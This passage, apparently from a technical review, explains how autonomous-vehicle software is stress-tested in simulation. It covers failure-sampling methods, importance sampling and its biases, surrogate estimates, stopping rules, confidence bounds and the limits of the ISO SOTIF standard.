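where the sum runs over everything the other car might do, *a*, and "next" is the situation that results. *Dynamic programming* solves this equation by working backwards from the failures. The program then chooses each action with probability

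*p*(*a*) · *v*(next) / *v*(now).

Suppose the other car has a 1% chance of braking, and the chance of a failure is 20% if it brakes and 0.1% if it doesn't. Then *v*(now) is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.003, and the program makes the car brake 67% of the time instead of 1%. When the program multiplies these probabilities along a whole test, the intermediate values of *v* cancel out, leaving *p*(τ) divided by the probability of failure at the start, which is exactly *f*(τ).

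The search is difficult because there are so many possible situations. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer tested a car turning left onto a through road. Each vehicle could be in one of 15 positions, at one of 15 speeds, in one of two lanes, with its turn signal on or off, which gives 900 states per vehicle. Two vehicles have 810,000 joint states, which a computer can handle, but five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. They therefore solved the problem separately for each pair of the tested car and one of the four others, and trained a neural network to combine the answers. Each of the four other cars could take seven actions at every step, giving 2,401 combinations, so they let only one car depart from its normal behaviour at a time. This leaves 28 choices, but the search cannot find failures in which two drivers do something unusual at the same moment.

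| How the program chose the other cars' actions | Tests that failed, two cars | Tests that failed, five cars |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as in assumed traffic | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| All actions equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | 22.2% |

The paper reports an increase of one to two orders of magnitude over its baselines, but this holds only against random testing and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous results so far. Making all actions equally likely narrows the gap to a factor of three with two cars and seven with five, but produces failures that are much less likely to occur. In one failure that dynamic programming found, a car switched on its turn signal but drove straight on, and the tested car pulled out in front of it.

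If the values of *v* were exact, every test that starts where a failure is possible would end in failure. The failure rates were 17% and 22%, so the estimates of *v* were probably still rough. The experiment also counted failures but did not measure how varied they were.

### Sampling failures and repairs together

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, sample failures without a table of states. They give every set of test conditions *x* a weight of

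*p*(*x*) · exp(*J*),

where *J* is a cost that rises as the outcome gets worse. A random walk then visits conditions in proportion to their weights. As in simulated annealing, it sometimes accepts a step to a lower weight, here with a probability equal to the ratio of the two weights. If *J* drops from 5 to 3 and the conditions are equally common, the walk accepts the step 14% of the time, so it can leave one failure and find another. A faster version also follows the slope of the cost, but it needs a simulator that can calculate that slope.

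The same procedure then searches for repairs by sampling designs of the system, giving more weight to those with a low average cost on the failures found so far. It next samples new failures for the best design and keeps alternating between the two steps, so that the tester doesn't judge a repaired system only by the failures of the previous design.

Dawson and Fan tried this on drone formations, power grids, an aircraft and robots, but not on driving software. In the drone and power-grid problems, two other methods wrongly indicated that the repaired design handled all its predicted failures. Running 100,000 random tests revealed a long tail of bad outcomes, and only the sampling approach accurately predicted the worst of them.

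The weights depend on severity as well as likelihood, so they do not reproduce *f*. If two failures are equally common but have severities of 3 and 6, the more severe one appears 20 times as often. A random walk can take a long time to cross from one failure mode to another if safe conditions lie between them. Dawson and Fan run several walks from different starting points, and can begin with flatter weights to make crossing easier.

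### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A *diffusion model* is the kind of neural network behind many image generators. It learns to remove noise from examples step by step, and can then turn pure noise into new examples. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* presents DiFS, a method that trains such a model to generate *disturbances*, such as sensor errors at every moment of a test. In its driving problem, a car crosses an intersection while misjudging another car's position and speed at 24 moments, so 96 numbers describe the errors in each test.

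DiFS works as follows:

1. Draw disturbances from their ordinary distribution, run the tests and record the scores.
2. Train the diffusion model on these results. It takes a desired score as an input.
3. Set a temporary threshold that the lowest-scoring 30% to 50% of tests fall below.
4. Ask the model for disturbances with scores between the failure threshold and the temporary one.
5. Run these tests, lower the temporary threshold in the same way, and retrain the model on the low-scoring results from all rounds.
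6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the temporary threshold reaches the failure threshold.

The temporary thresholds let the model learn from near misses when it has no failures to learn from. In a simulated moon lander, random disturbances cause a failure about once in 1.8 million runs. If each round only reached events half as likely as those in the round before, reaching the failures would take 21 rounds. DiFS had a budget of 100,000 runs in batches of 10,000, enough for 10 rounds, and two thirds of the tests it generated at the end produced failures. It probably progressed faster because it aimed for scores well below the current threshold.

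The paper measures failure rate, coverage and density. The *failure rate* here is the share of generated tests that fail. *Coverage* is the share of true failures with a generated failure in their neighbourhood, which extends to the fifth-nearest true failure. *Density* measures fidelity. For each generated failure, the tester counts how many neighbourhoods contain it, divides by five, and averages the results. A model that repeatedly produced one failure, in a spot where six neighbourhoods overlap, would have an excellent density of 1.2 but, with 1,000 true failures, a coverage of only 0.6%.

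AST did something similar on the lander. It had the highest failure rate, 91% compared with 67% for DiFS. But it covered only 3% of the true failures, while DiFS covered 88%. On an aircraft's ground-avoidance system with 1,200 disturbance values, DiFS covered 98% and AST 0.2%. DiFS also had the best density and coverage on the driving problem.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* extends the method to any starting situation at an intersection, with a separate model for each road the other car may come from.

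| Other car comes from | Random tests that fail | Generated tests that fail | Density | Coverage | Coverage of the cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 690,000 | 21% | 0.90 | 0.80 | no failures found |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

From the north, the cross-entropy method caused failures more often, in 1.3% of tests, but covered about half as much. From the west, the diffusion model missed more than half of the true failures even though its density was high. A tester could not have noticed this from the generated failures alone. Collecting the true failures took 50 million random simulations for the west and 707 million for the south.

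### A commercial truck planner

Most of these experiments used simple driver models that crash fairly easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied AST and DiFS to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck, adding errors to the truck's perceived position of a nearby vehicle during a cut-in. In random tests, a standard driver model crashed 40% of the time, while the commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000 tests.

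After 1,000 training runs each, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 tests and DiFS in about 3%. The strategy AST learned also caused a collision in all 200 tests with a slightly longer or shorter cut-in distance. The errors DiFS generated were much more likely than AST's. Warner and colleagues also describe DiFS's failures as more diverse, but they ran their cluster analysis only on AST's failures, and DiFS had produced just nine collisions. They could not measure coverage because they had no failures from random testing to compare against.

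They classed four of the nine collisions as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 m/s² to avoid them. But a planner that reacted sooner might have prevented some of these crashes. On average, the required braking passed this limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, while the time to collision had dropped below 1.5 seconds about two seconds earlier.

### Varying the start as well as the behaviour

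An agent usually trains from a narrow range of starting positions and speeds, so it can miss failures that need a different start. *Dynasto* also searches over those starting conditions, and it counts only collisions that the other car did not force. Its tests have one other car on a two-lane highway in a simple two-dimensional simulator.

The validity check requires the other car to leave a safe distance when it cuts in or brakes. If the tested car drives at 25 m/s and the other at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 5 m/s², that distance is

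(25² − 20²)/(2 × 5) + 25 × 0.2 + 5 = 32.5 m,

where 0.2 seconds is the reaction time and the last 5 m are a fixed margin. A crash after a cut-in at 20 m is therefore invalid, while one after a cut-in at 35 m counts. The check also discards crashes in which the other car accelerates into the tested car from behind.

Dynasto uses 3,000 of its 4,000 tests to train an agent that drives the other car. The agent can change lanes, speed up, slow down, or keep its lane and speed, and it receives a large bonus reward when a test produces a valid failure. In the remaining 1,000 tests, a genetic algorithm replays the agent's recorded actions from new starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds, while the tested car reacts anew in each test.

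Dynasto groups the failures by turning each one into a list of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collision", and counting how many events must change to turn one list into another. This produced roughly 12 patterns for each of two driving controllers. In some, the tested car changed lanes with too little room or failed to brake for a slowing car. In another, the tested car copied the other car's lane change too closely and hit it from the side.

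Dynasto found up to 70% more of these clusters than the other methods. It found about 50% more than an agent without the search over starting conditions, and about 20% more than a version that trained the agent and searched the starting conditions at the same time. These counts depend on the clustering settings.

Replacing the genetic algorithm with random starting conditions made little difference to the variety of failures found. The genetic algorithm found about 10% more clusters on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. It found more individual failures, with 31% more for one controller. Most of the added variety therefore seems to come from varying the starting conditions, whether or not a genetic algorithm chooses them, and the algorithm mainly adds examples of patterns that random starts also reveal.

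All the failures Dynasto found still come from one type of road. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) varies the type of situation. It uses language models to turn US records of crashes involving automated vehicles into new simulated scenarios, with four types of road, three kinds of movement by other vehicles, and work zones. A tester could run a search like Dynasto's within each scenario. However, crash records only cover situations in which some automated vehicle has already crashed.

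## Turning the failures found into a failure rate

A tester who has found every failure of version B, the invented software with three failure regions, still can't tell how often it will crash, because that also depends on how often traffic takes the car into each region. The exposures used earlier add up to a failure rate of 0.0002. In a city where the third region comes up ten times as often, its exposure rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the same software has a failure rate of 0.0011.

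Written as a formula,

failure rate = Σ *p*(*x*) · *F*(*x*),

where the sum runs over all concrete tests, *p*(*x*) is the exposure of test *x*, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the test fails and 0 if it passes. If the same test can pass in one run and fail in the next, *F*(*x*) is its probability of failing. With continuous parameters, an integral replaces the sum.

The result is a rate per situation. To get a rate per mile, the tester multiplies it by the number of such situations per mile. If the car meets a cut-in every five miles, 0.0002 failures per cut-in become 0.00004 failures per mile from cut-ins alone.

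### Importance sampling

Drawing tests from *p* and counting the failures gives the rate directly, but good software may never fail in such a sample, as with the commercial truck planner that Warner and colleagues tested. *Importance sampling* draws the tests from a distribution *q* that favours failures, then applies the same weights that corrected version A's failure count earlier:

failure rate ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *F*(*x_i*) · *p*(*x_i*)/*q*(*x_i*),

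where *x*₁ to *x_N* are the tests drawn from *q*. The ratio *p*/*q* is the weight of a test.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 tests on version B, with 20% in each failure region and the rest elsewhere. Suppose also that the tests within each region follow the exposure distribution.

| Region | Exposure | Share of tests | Weight of each test | Expected failures | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
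| First | 0.00005 | 20% | 0.00025 | 200 | 0.00005 |
| Second | 0.00005 | 20% | 0.00025 | 200 | 0.00005 |
| Third | 0.0001 | 20% | 0.0005 | 200 | 0.0001 |
| Everywhere else | 0.9998 | 40% | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to the true rate of 0.0002, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.000188 to 0.000212. Random draws from traffic would need about 5.7 million runs to be as precise.

The best possible *q* is the failure distribution from the previous section, which would send 25%, 25% and 50% of the tests to the three regions. Every test would then fail with a weight of 0.0002, so a single run would give the failure rate. But a tester needs to know the failure rate to calculate that weight, so practical methods can only approximate this distribution.

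### When the sampler misses a failure mode

Weighting can't correct for failures that *q* never samples. Suppose the tester doesn't know about the third region and runs 30% of the tests in each of the other two. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00005/0.3, or 1/6,000. About 600 of the 1,000 tests fail, so the estimate is (600 × 1/6,000)/1,000 = 0.0001, half the true rate.

The confidence interval, about 0.000095 to 0.000105, does not reveal the problem. It is narrower than the interval from the sampler that reached all three regions, because it measures only how much the weighted results vary among the tests that ran. With ten times as many tests, it would shrink further around the wrong value.

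Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this can happen even when *q* can reach every failure. In their example, a failure occurs when a normally distributed quantity is either very high or very low, and the sampler is centred on the high failures. If the quantity is standard normal and failures lie above 3 and below −3, their total probability is 0.0027, but a sampler centred on 3 draws a value below −3 only about once in a billion tests. The estimate is correct on average over endless repetitions, but practically every experiment anyone could run would give about 0.00135, half the true rate.

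They warn that two popular kinds of method carry this risk, the cross-entropy method and the family that includes *subset simulation*. Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. The tester estimates the chance of a score below 10 m, then the chance that such a test also scores below 5 m, and so on down to the failure threshold, and multiplies these chances. If all the tests that pass the early steps lead towards one failure region, the estimate omits any others. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques and see scenarios with many parameters as a key limitation.

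How much a missed failure mode matters is debatable. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives an example in which 1,000 runs almost certainly miss one region and underestimate the probability by about 46%. It calls this arguably acceptable because the estimate still has the right order of magnitude. An error of that size may be acceptable when deciding whether software is a thousand times too dangerous, but not when comparing two releases. The error can also be much larger. If the missed region accounted for 99% of failures, the estimate would be 100 times too low.

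Arief and colleagues address this by estimating an upper bound on the failure rate. They train a classifier to mark a region large enough to contain every failure, then use importance sampling to calculate how often traffic enters that region. The result is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if a failing test still fails when any parameter becomes more extreme. The wedge in the cut-in example meets this condition, but the buggy patch does not.

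### Mixing in tests from ordinary traffic

Another safeguard is to draw some of the tests from the exposure distribution itself. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the mixture

*q*(*x*) = α · *q_s*(*x*) + (1 − α) · *p*(*x*),

where *q_s* concentrates on the failures that a surrogate model predicts. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), however badly the surrogate does.

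Suppose the tester who missed the third region sets α to 0.9, so that about 100 of the 1,000 tests come from ordinary traffic. The chance that any of them lands in that region is 1%. In the other 99% of experiments, the estimate is still about 0.0001. When a test lands there, its weight is 10, which adds 10/1,000 to the estimate and raises it to 0.0101, about 50 times the true rate. The average over many experiments is the true rate, 0.0002, but no single experiment gives a result near it.

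The mixture therefore removes the bias but adds a great deal of variance. The true standard error in this example is about 0.001, five times the failure rate, but a tester whose sample missed the region would calculate about 0.000003. The tester needs about 30,000 draws from *p*, or 300,000 tests in all, to have a 95% chance of reaching the region through ordinary traffic.

Because the weights have a maximum, Dietrich and colleagues can derive an upper bound that holds even if the surrogate missed a failure mode. With confidence 1 − β, the failure rate is at most

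estimate + √(2*V* ln(2/β)/*N*) + 7*W* ln(2/β)/(3(*N* − 1)),

where *V* is the variance of the weighted results and *W* is the largest possible weight. With 1,000 tests, 95% confidence and *W* = 10, the last term alone is 0.086, over 400 times version B's failure rate. A thousand random tests without a failure would support a bound of 0.003.

The advantage appears with larger samples, because the last term shrinks as 1/*N*, while the margin of an ordinary random sample shrinks as 1/√*N*. Dietrich and colleagues found roughly these two rates in a test of adaptive cruise control. For version B, however, the importance sampling bound would become tighter than the ordinary one only after more than 13 million runs, even with a surrogate that covered all three regions.

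### Waymo's sampling method

Sinha and colleagues at Waymo developed *Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling* (BAMS) to find failures and estimate their rate in the same process. They use 44,911 segments of logged driving as the exposure distribution and treat each as equally likely, so the failure rate is the share of segments in which the simulated car fails.

Each segment has 32 simulated continuations. The score is based on the shortest time to collision in each one, and takes the value that a quarter of them fall below. An expensive run uses all 32 continuations. A cheap run uses five, so it costs 5/32 as much but gives a noisier score. The method works as follows:

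1. Describe each segment by 12 numbers, which neural networks derive from a top-down image of the road, the other road users and the car's motion.
2. Spend the equivalent of 20 expensive runs on random segments.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores. It gives every segment in the log a predicted probability of failure, *P*.
4. Calculate *P*(1 − *P*) for each segment and average it over the log. Choose the run, cheap or expensive, that should reduce this average most for its cost, and repeat until the batch has used up the equivalent of 15 expensive runs.
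5. Run the batch, refit the model, and choose a second batch in the same way.
6. Draw a larger sample with probabilities proportional to *P*^2.5, run it at full cost, and weight the results to get the failure rate.

*P*(1 − *P*) is 0.25 for a segment that is equally likely to pass or fail, and about 0.01 for one whose outcome the model predicts with 99% confidence. If the log contains 100 similar segments with *P* = 0.5, they add 25 to the total before averaging, while an isolated segment with the same *P* adds 0.25. Testing one of the 100 similar segments also updates the model's predictions for the other 99, so the method tests there first.

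A single criterion for choosing tests can serve both discovery and estimation because most of the uncertainty about the failure rate comes from situations that are common in traffic and unlike anything tested so far. A failure in one of those situations is also likely to be new and worth fixing. But the criterion gives little reason to look for new failures that are very rare, since they hardly affect the rate. It also can't direct tests to failures where the model confidently predicts a pass.

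Sinha and colleagues set the failure threshold at 0.43 seconds so that exactly 1% of the segments, about 449, counted as failures. The final sample in step 6 was five times that number, roughly 2,246 segments, so the 50 units used to train the model are a small part of the total. In the table, the relative variance is the variance of the estimated rate divided by the square of the true rate.

| Method | Share of failures found | Relative variance |
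|---|---|---|
| BAMS | 51% | 0.0085 |
| BAMS with expensive runs only | 39% | 0.0097 |
| Same model, cheap and expensive runs chosen at random | 46% | 0.0143 |
| Same model, expensive runs chosen at random | 37% | 0.057 |
| Cross-entropy method | 10% | 0.044 |
| Importance sampling by predicted difficulty | 5% | 0.054 |
| Monte Carlo | 5% | 0.135 |

BAMS found ten times as many failures as either Monte Carlo sampling or importance sampling based on predicted difficulty. The variance of its failure-rate estimate was about 15 times smaller than Monte Carlo's and 6 times smaller than importance sampling's. The paper counts each failing segment as an "issue", but many may share a cause. Choosing the training runs carefully improved the rate estimate more than it improved discovery. With compute-intensive runs only, it reduced the variance nearly sixfold but raised the share of failures found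 by just two percentage points.

The comparison with Monte Carlo probably exaggerates the gain in precision from BAMS. Ordinary random sampling of 2,246 segments at a failure rate of 1% should have a relative variance of about 0.044, a third of the figure reported for the baseline. Sinha and colleagues based the baseline's sampling on random scores, and the resulting unequal weights may explain the extra variance. The variance of BAMS is about a fifth of 0.044.

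A tester who only wants to find failures can find more by running the segments with the highest *P*. The top 2,246 contained about 80% of the failures. But the other segments would have no chance of selection, so weighting couldn't produce an unbiased failure rate.

Drawing segments in proportion to *P*^2.5 gives every segment some chance of being drawn, but one with *P* = 0.01 is almost 18,000 times less likely to be drawn than one with *P* = 0.5. If the model wrongly gives a low *P* to a whole group of failing segments, the estimate will usually miss them, as in the example with version B. Sinha and colleagues chose the exponent because it gave the lowest relative variance in a tuning study, which a tester of new software couldn't easily repeat. Their method found every failure in an artificial problem with two failure modes, but the failure rate there was 0.5%, or one in 200. At a rate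 of one in 10,000, the Waymo log would contain only four or five failing segments.

### Scenario libraries and surrogate estimates

Other methods also use a model to decide where to test, but some take the final rate from the simulator and others take it from the model. Feng and colleagues start with a *scenario library*, a list of the cases that matter most for the rate. They multiply each cut-in's exposure by the probability that a standard driver model has an accident in it, and keep the grid cells where this product is high, which are 342 of the 3,420. In the final evaluation, 90% of the tests come from the library and 10% are spread evenly over the other cells.

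Spreading that 10% evenly across the grid's cells reaches rare situations sooner than drawing it from traffic would. A cell with an exposure of 0.00001 comes up about once in 31,000 tests instead of once in a million, and a failure there has a weight of 0.3 instead of nearly 10. Spreading tests evenly is practical only when the grid is small.

A library built for one driver model may not suit the car under test. Feng and colleagues therefore ran 50 opening tests and 50 adaptive ones to correct the library, then about 21 more to estimate the accident rate. These 121 or so tests brought the 95% interval to within 20% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision took 2,090 tests with the uncorrected library and 190,000 with random draws from traffic. But only about two of the last 21 tests would come from outside the library, so they were unlikely to reveal a region that the first 100 had missed.

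Gong and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to the simulator scores and calculate the accident rate from its predictions, instead of weighting the simulator results. The rate is the total exposure of every cut-in predicted to fail. They choose each new test using nearly the same criterion as BAMS, averaging the square root of *P*(1 − *P*) over the exposure distribution. After 83 tests, 70% of their repeated experiments were within 10% of the true rate. They estimate that Feng and colleagues' adaptive library needs 121 tests for the same accuracy.

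Adding a coarser simulator with longer time steps cut the computation needed by about half. The saving depends on how informative the coarse runs are. With five-second steps, the coarse simulator produced false accidents, and the method needed over 60 units of computation, compared with about 40 for the better coarse simulators and 82 for the detailed simulator alone. The method partly allows for this by using fewer coarse runs when they provide little information.

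Moss and colleagues also calculate the rate from a surrogate when the system always gives the same result for the same input. They tested a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft, varying the distance to the runway and the angle of approach. Of 999 tests, 571 failed, but the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. Drawing 999 approaches at random from the assumed distribution would have produced about six failures. The method now supplements the aircraft's certification process with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

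A surrogate estimate can also miss a failure region. In an experiment on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, 90 tests chosen only to refine the known boundary gave an estimated failure probability that was off by 94% on average. The error was 4.4% with tests chosen only for exploration and 3.6% with an equal mix of Moss and colleagues' three formulas, so most of the improvement came from exploration.

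Estimating the failure rate from a surrogate model takes fewer simulator runs than weighting simulator results, but the model's errors carry over into the estimated rate. For example, if the model predicts a pass throughout the buggy patch, the patch adds nothing to the rate. Feng et al. and Sinha et al. use the model only to choose tests, so a test that happens to hit an unexpected failure can still correct the estimate.

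### A crash rate for whole trips

The methods above estimate rates for single situations. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how to estimate crashes per mile in simulated city traffic. Their exposure distribution is a model of how other drivers behave from moment to moment. At each step, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjust the probabilities of these errors until the mix of simulated crashes matches real crash statistics.

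To make dangerous events more common, the program looks for moments when another driver's next move could cause a crash. It picks the most critical driver and makes that driver's dangerous moves more likely, while everyone else drives normally. A trip's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If the program raises the chance of a dangerous move from one in 10,000 to one in ten, the step has a weight of 0.001 when the driver makes the move and about 1.1 when the driver doesn't. After 20 moments without the dangerous move, the trip's weight is about 8, so trips with many critical moments can make the estimate much more variable.

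The program treats the software under test as a black box, so it estimates which moves are dangerous by predicting how a human driver would handle them. Failures that no human driver would have can still occur, but the program doesn't make them more frequent.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the method to estimate that the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe crashes 0.00301 times per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also showed that the software couldn't get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, and its developers then fixed these problems. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. That match is partly a result of the calibration, so it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction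 of crashes in another city. Even a tenfold error would leave Autoware far worse than human drivers, but for software close to the human rate, a twofold error could change whether it is rated better or worse than they are.

### Errors in the exposure data

Li and colleagues criticise papers that report failure rates without evidence that the results reflect real-world outcomes. The exposure distribution often lacks such evidence, because a confidence interval usually treats it as exact. Version B's third region, with an exposure of 0.0001, would contain about 41 of the 414,770 cut-ins that Feng and colleagues extracted. Random variation in a count that small makes the region's exposure uncertain by about 30% either way. A set of 11,701 recorded cut-ins, the size Liu and colleagues used for a separate pass-or-fail test, would contain about one case from the region and have a 31% chance of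 containing none. If it contained none, the region's estimated exposure would be zero unless the tester smoothed the data, and even a perfect map of failures would give half the true rate.

Running more simulations doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the traffic data. In a lane-change example, *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (2019) found that including this uncertainty made an upper bound about 1.5 times the bound from simulation uncertainty alone. The simulation uncertainty shrank as the number of runs grew, but the uncertainty from the traffic data stayed the same. Only more traffic data can reduce it, and halving it takes about four times as much data.

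The right distribution may also depend on the software. Liu and colleagues point out that a car can avoid some cut-ins by staying out of other drivers' blind spots. Cut-ins recorded around human drivers don't show how often a particular automated car will provoke one. Moss and colleagues emphasise that their failure probability depends largely on the assumed distribution of approaches, which they chose by hand rather than learned from flight data.

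### Errors in the simulator

Gong and colleagues showed how much a single simulator setting can change the failure rate. They ran the same car model through the same 414,770 cut-ins each time, changing only the time step, and counted a gap below 3 m as an accident.

| Time step | Accident rate | Difference from the finest step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.00149 | – |
| 0.5 s | 0.00138 | 8% lower |
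| 1 s | 0.00120 | 19% lower |
| 2 s | 0.00111 | 25% lower |
| 5 s | 0.00473 | 217% higher |

Moderately long time steps make the simulator miss some accidents, while the longest step adds false ones. An estimate from the simulator with 2-second steps could have a confidence interval of 1% and still be 25% too low. Weighting can't correct this because some of the pass-or-fail results are wrong.

Comparing simulated tests with physical ones can reveal simulator errors. Moss and colleagues suggest choosing a representative set of runway approaches that are safe to fly and checking whether the detector gives the same results in the air as in simulation. This set leaves out the dangerous approaches, where a simulator error could matter most.

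## Deciding when to stop and what the tests allow one to claim

More traffic data and a better simulator can always improve an estimate, so a tester needs a rule for when to stop. The rule affects what the tester can claim afterwards, because some rules tend to end the tests when the results make the software look better than it is.

### Four stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out, as Tu and colleagues did after 1,000 tests per scenario. A budget depends on money and computer time, so having spent it is no evidence that the software is safe. But setting the number of tests before seeing any results has a statistical advantage, because a lucky run can't end the tests early.

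Another rule is to stop after a set number of tests in a row without a new failure mode. Suppose the software has ten failure modes, each of which comes up in one of every 10,000 situations, and the tester stops after 1,000 tests without a new one. If the tests are random draws from traffic, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 miss all ten modes. The rule is even less reliable for a search, because a search that gets stuck in one failure region stops finding new modes, so the rule ends it sooner than a search that explores more widely.

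Testers who use a surrogate model to divide the parameter space into pass, fail and unknown regions can stop once the unknown region is small enough, say 5% of the space. In the cut-in rectangle, a strip 1.5 m/s wide covering every gap from 0 to 90 m fills 5%. If that strip lies around equal speeds, it contains the most common cut-ins on the road, so it is safer to limit the unknown region's exposure, meaning its share of real cut-ins, than its volume. Testers can also meet the limit without running any tests if they lower the confidence level required to count a point as a pass. And a small unknown region doesn't rule out failures where the model confidently predicts a pass, as it might in the buggy patch.

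A tester estimating a failure rate can stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough. With importance sampling, however, the interval may be narrow because the sample has missed a failure mode, as happened with version B's third region. A tester who checks the interval after every batch and stops as soon as it is narrow will tend to stop before seeing the first failure from a region that the sampler undersamples.

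Whichever rule ended the search, the tester can check the result by drawing a fixed number of fresh tests from the exposure distribution and running them all. If these tests reveal a failure mode that the search missed, the search stopped too early. With 3,000 tests, a failure mode that occurs in one of every 1,000 situations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

### No failures in 3 million tests

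If the failure rate is *r*, the chance that *N* independent tests drawn from the exposure distribution all pass is (1 − *r*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*rN*) when *r* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. After *N* passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

3/*N*.

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000,000, a tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure. At a minute per test, that takes 5.7 years on one machine or about two days on 1,000 machines. If a car meets a cut-in every five miles, collecting 3 million cut-ins on the road would take 15 million miles.

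Each failure raises the number of tests needed:

| Failures | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*N* | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*N* | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*N* | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*N* | 7.8 million |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans 3 million tests, sees one failure and then extends the series to 4.7 million has two chances to succeed. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000,000, the extension raises the chance of wrongly claiming a lower rate from 5% to about 7.6%. If the developers fix the failure instead, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier passes came from different software.

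This formula doesn't apply to tests chosen by a search, because it requires every test to be an independent draw with probability *r* of failing. If a search settles around its lowest score, as in the earlier example, 3 million passes might include only 100 random draws from traffic. Those 100 draws have a 90% chance of missing a failure region with an exposure of 0.001, so the tester might claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000,000 when the true rate is 1,000 times higher.

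A search usually picks harder tests than traffic does, and its passes can help bound the failure rate in traffic, *r*, if the tester knows how likely each test was to be picked. Suppose the tests are independent draws from a distribution *q*, and *q*(*x*) is at least *c* times the exposure *p*(*x*) at every point. Each test then fails with probability at least *cr*, so *N* passes give an upper bound on *r* of 3/(*cN*). If a tenth of the draws come from ordinary traffic, *c* is at least 0.1, and 3 million passes support a bound of 1 in 100,000. An ordinary optimiser has no chance of picking most points, so *c* is zero and its passes give no bound.

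### Failure modes that nobody has seen

The 3/*N* bound limits the total failure rate but gives no information about how many kinds of failure are still undiscovered. A tester who has seen many failures can estimate this from the rarest ones. Suppose that 200 failures drawn from the exposure distribution fall into 12 modes, and that four of these modes appeared only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the share of failures that belong to unseen modes is

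modes seen exactly once / number of failures = 4/200 = 2%.

This works because any of the 200 failures could have come last. Four of them have modes that don't appear among the other 199, so each of those four would have been a new discovery if it had come last. The next failure should therefore be new about 2% of the time.

Marcel Böhme brought the estimate into software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as a search for new species, where each test is a sampled animal and each kind of program behaviour is a species. The estimate requires independent draws from a distribution that stays the same, and a clear rule for deciding which failures belong together. In a search, the draws are not independent and their distribution changes. The search might find the same easy failure modes hundreds of times, so no mode appears exactly once and the estimate is zero.

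The estimate depends just as much on how the tester groups failures. If the tester treats each of the 200 failures as its own mode, every mode appears once and the estimate is 100%, but merging the four rare modes into larger ones reduces it to zero. Clustering with a minimum group size, as in *SimFusion*, would remove the rare modes that the estimate depends on.

Even with good data, 200 failures give only a rough estimate. If two other modes appeared exactly twice, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or almost 5%. The estimate also doesn't give the number of missing modes, since the 2% could belong to a single mode or to a hundred very rare ones.

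### What the ISO standards ask for

ISO 21448 is the main standard for hazards arising from how driving software interacts with its surroundings. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. When a test hits the buggy patch, the patch moves from the unknown hazardous area to the known hazardous area. Developers should make the unknown hazardous area as small as possible and show that the likelihood of meeting such a scenario is "sufficiently small".

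The standard, titled "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk. But Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) point out in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that it has no metric for the number or frequency of hazardous scenarios, and they consider it unclear when a manufacturer may release a system. After reviewing 159 papers, they concluded that existing ways of generating scenarios don't meet the standard's requirements.

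The Good–Turing estimate can supply one such figure. At a failure rate of 0.0002, collecting 200 failures takes about a million tests. If 2% of failures belong to unseen modes, the chance of finding a new mode in the next test is 0.0002 × 0.02, or 4 in a million.

This figure applies only to the types of situation tested. Birkemeyer and colleagues describe a scenario in five levels: the road, its signs and markings, longer-lasting temporary changes such as construction sites, moving objects, and the weather. The cut-in example varies only the moving objects, so running more cut-in tests on an open road cannot reveal a failure that occurs only at a construction site.

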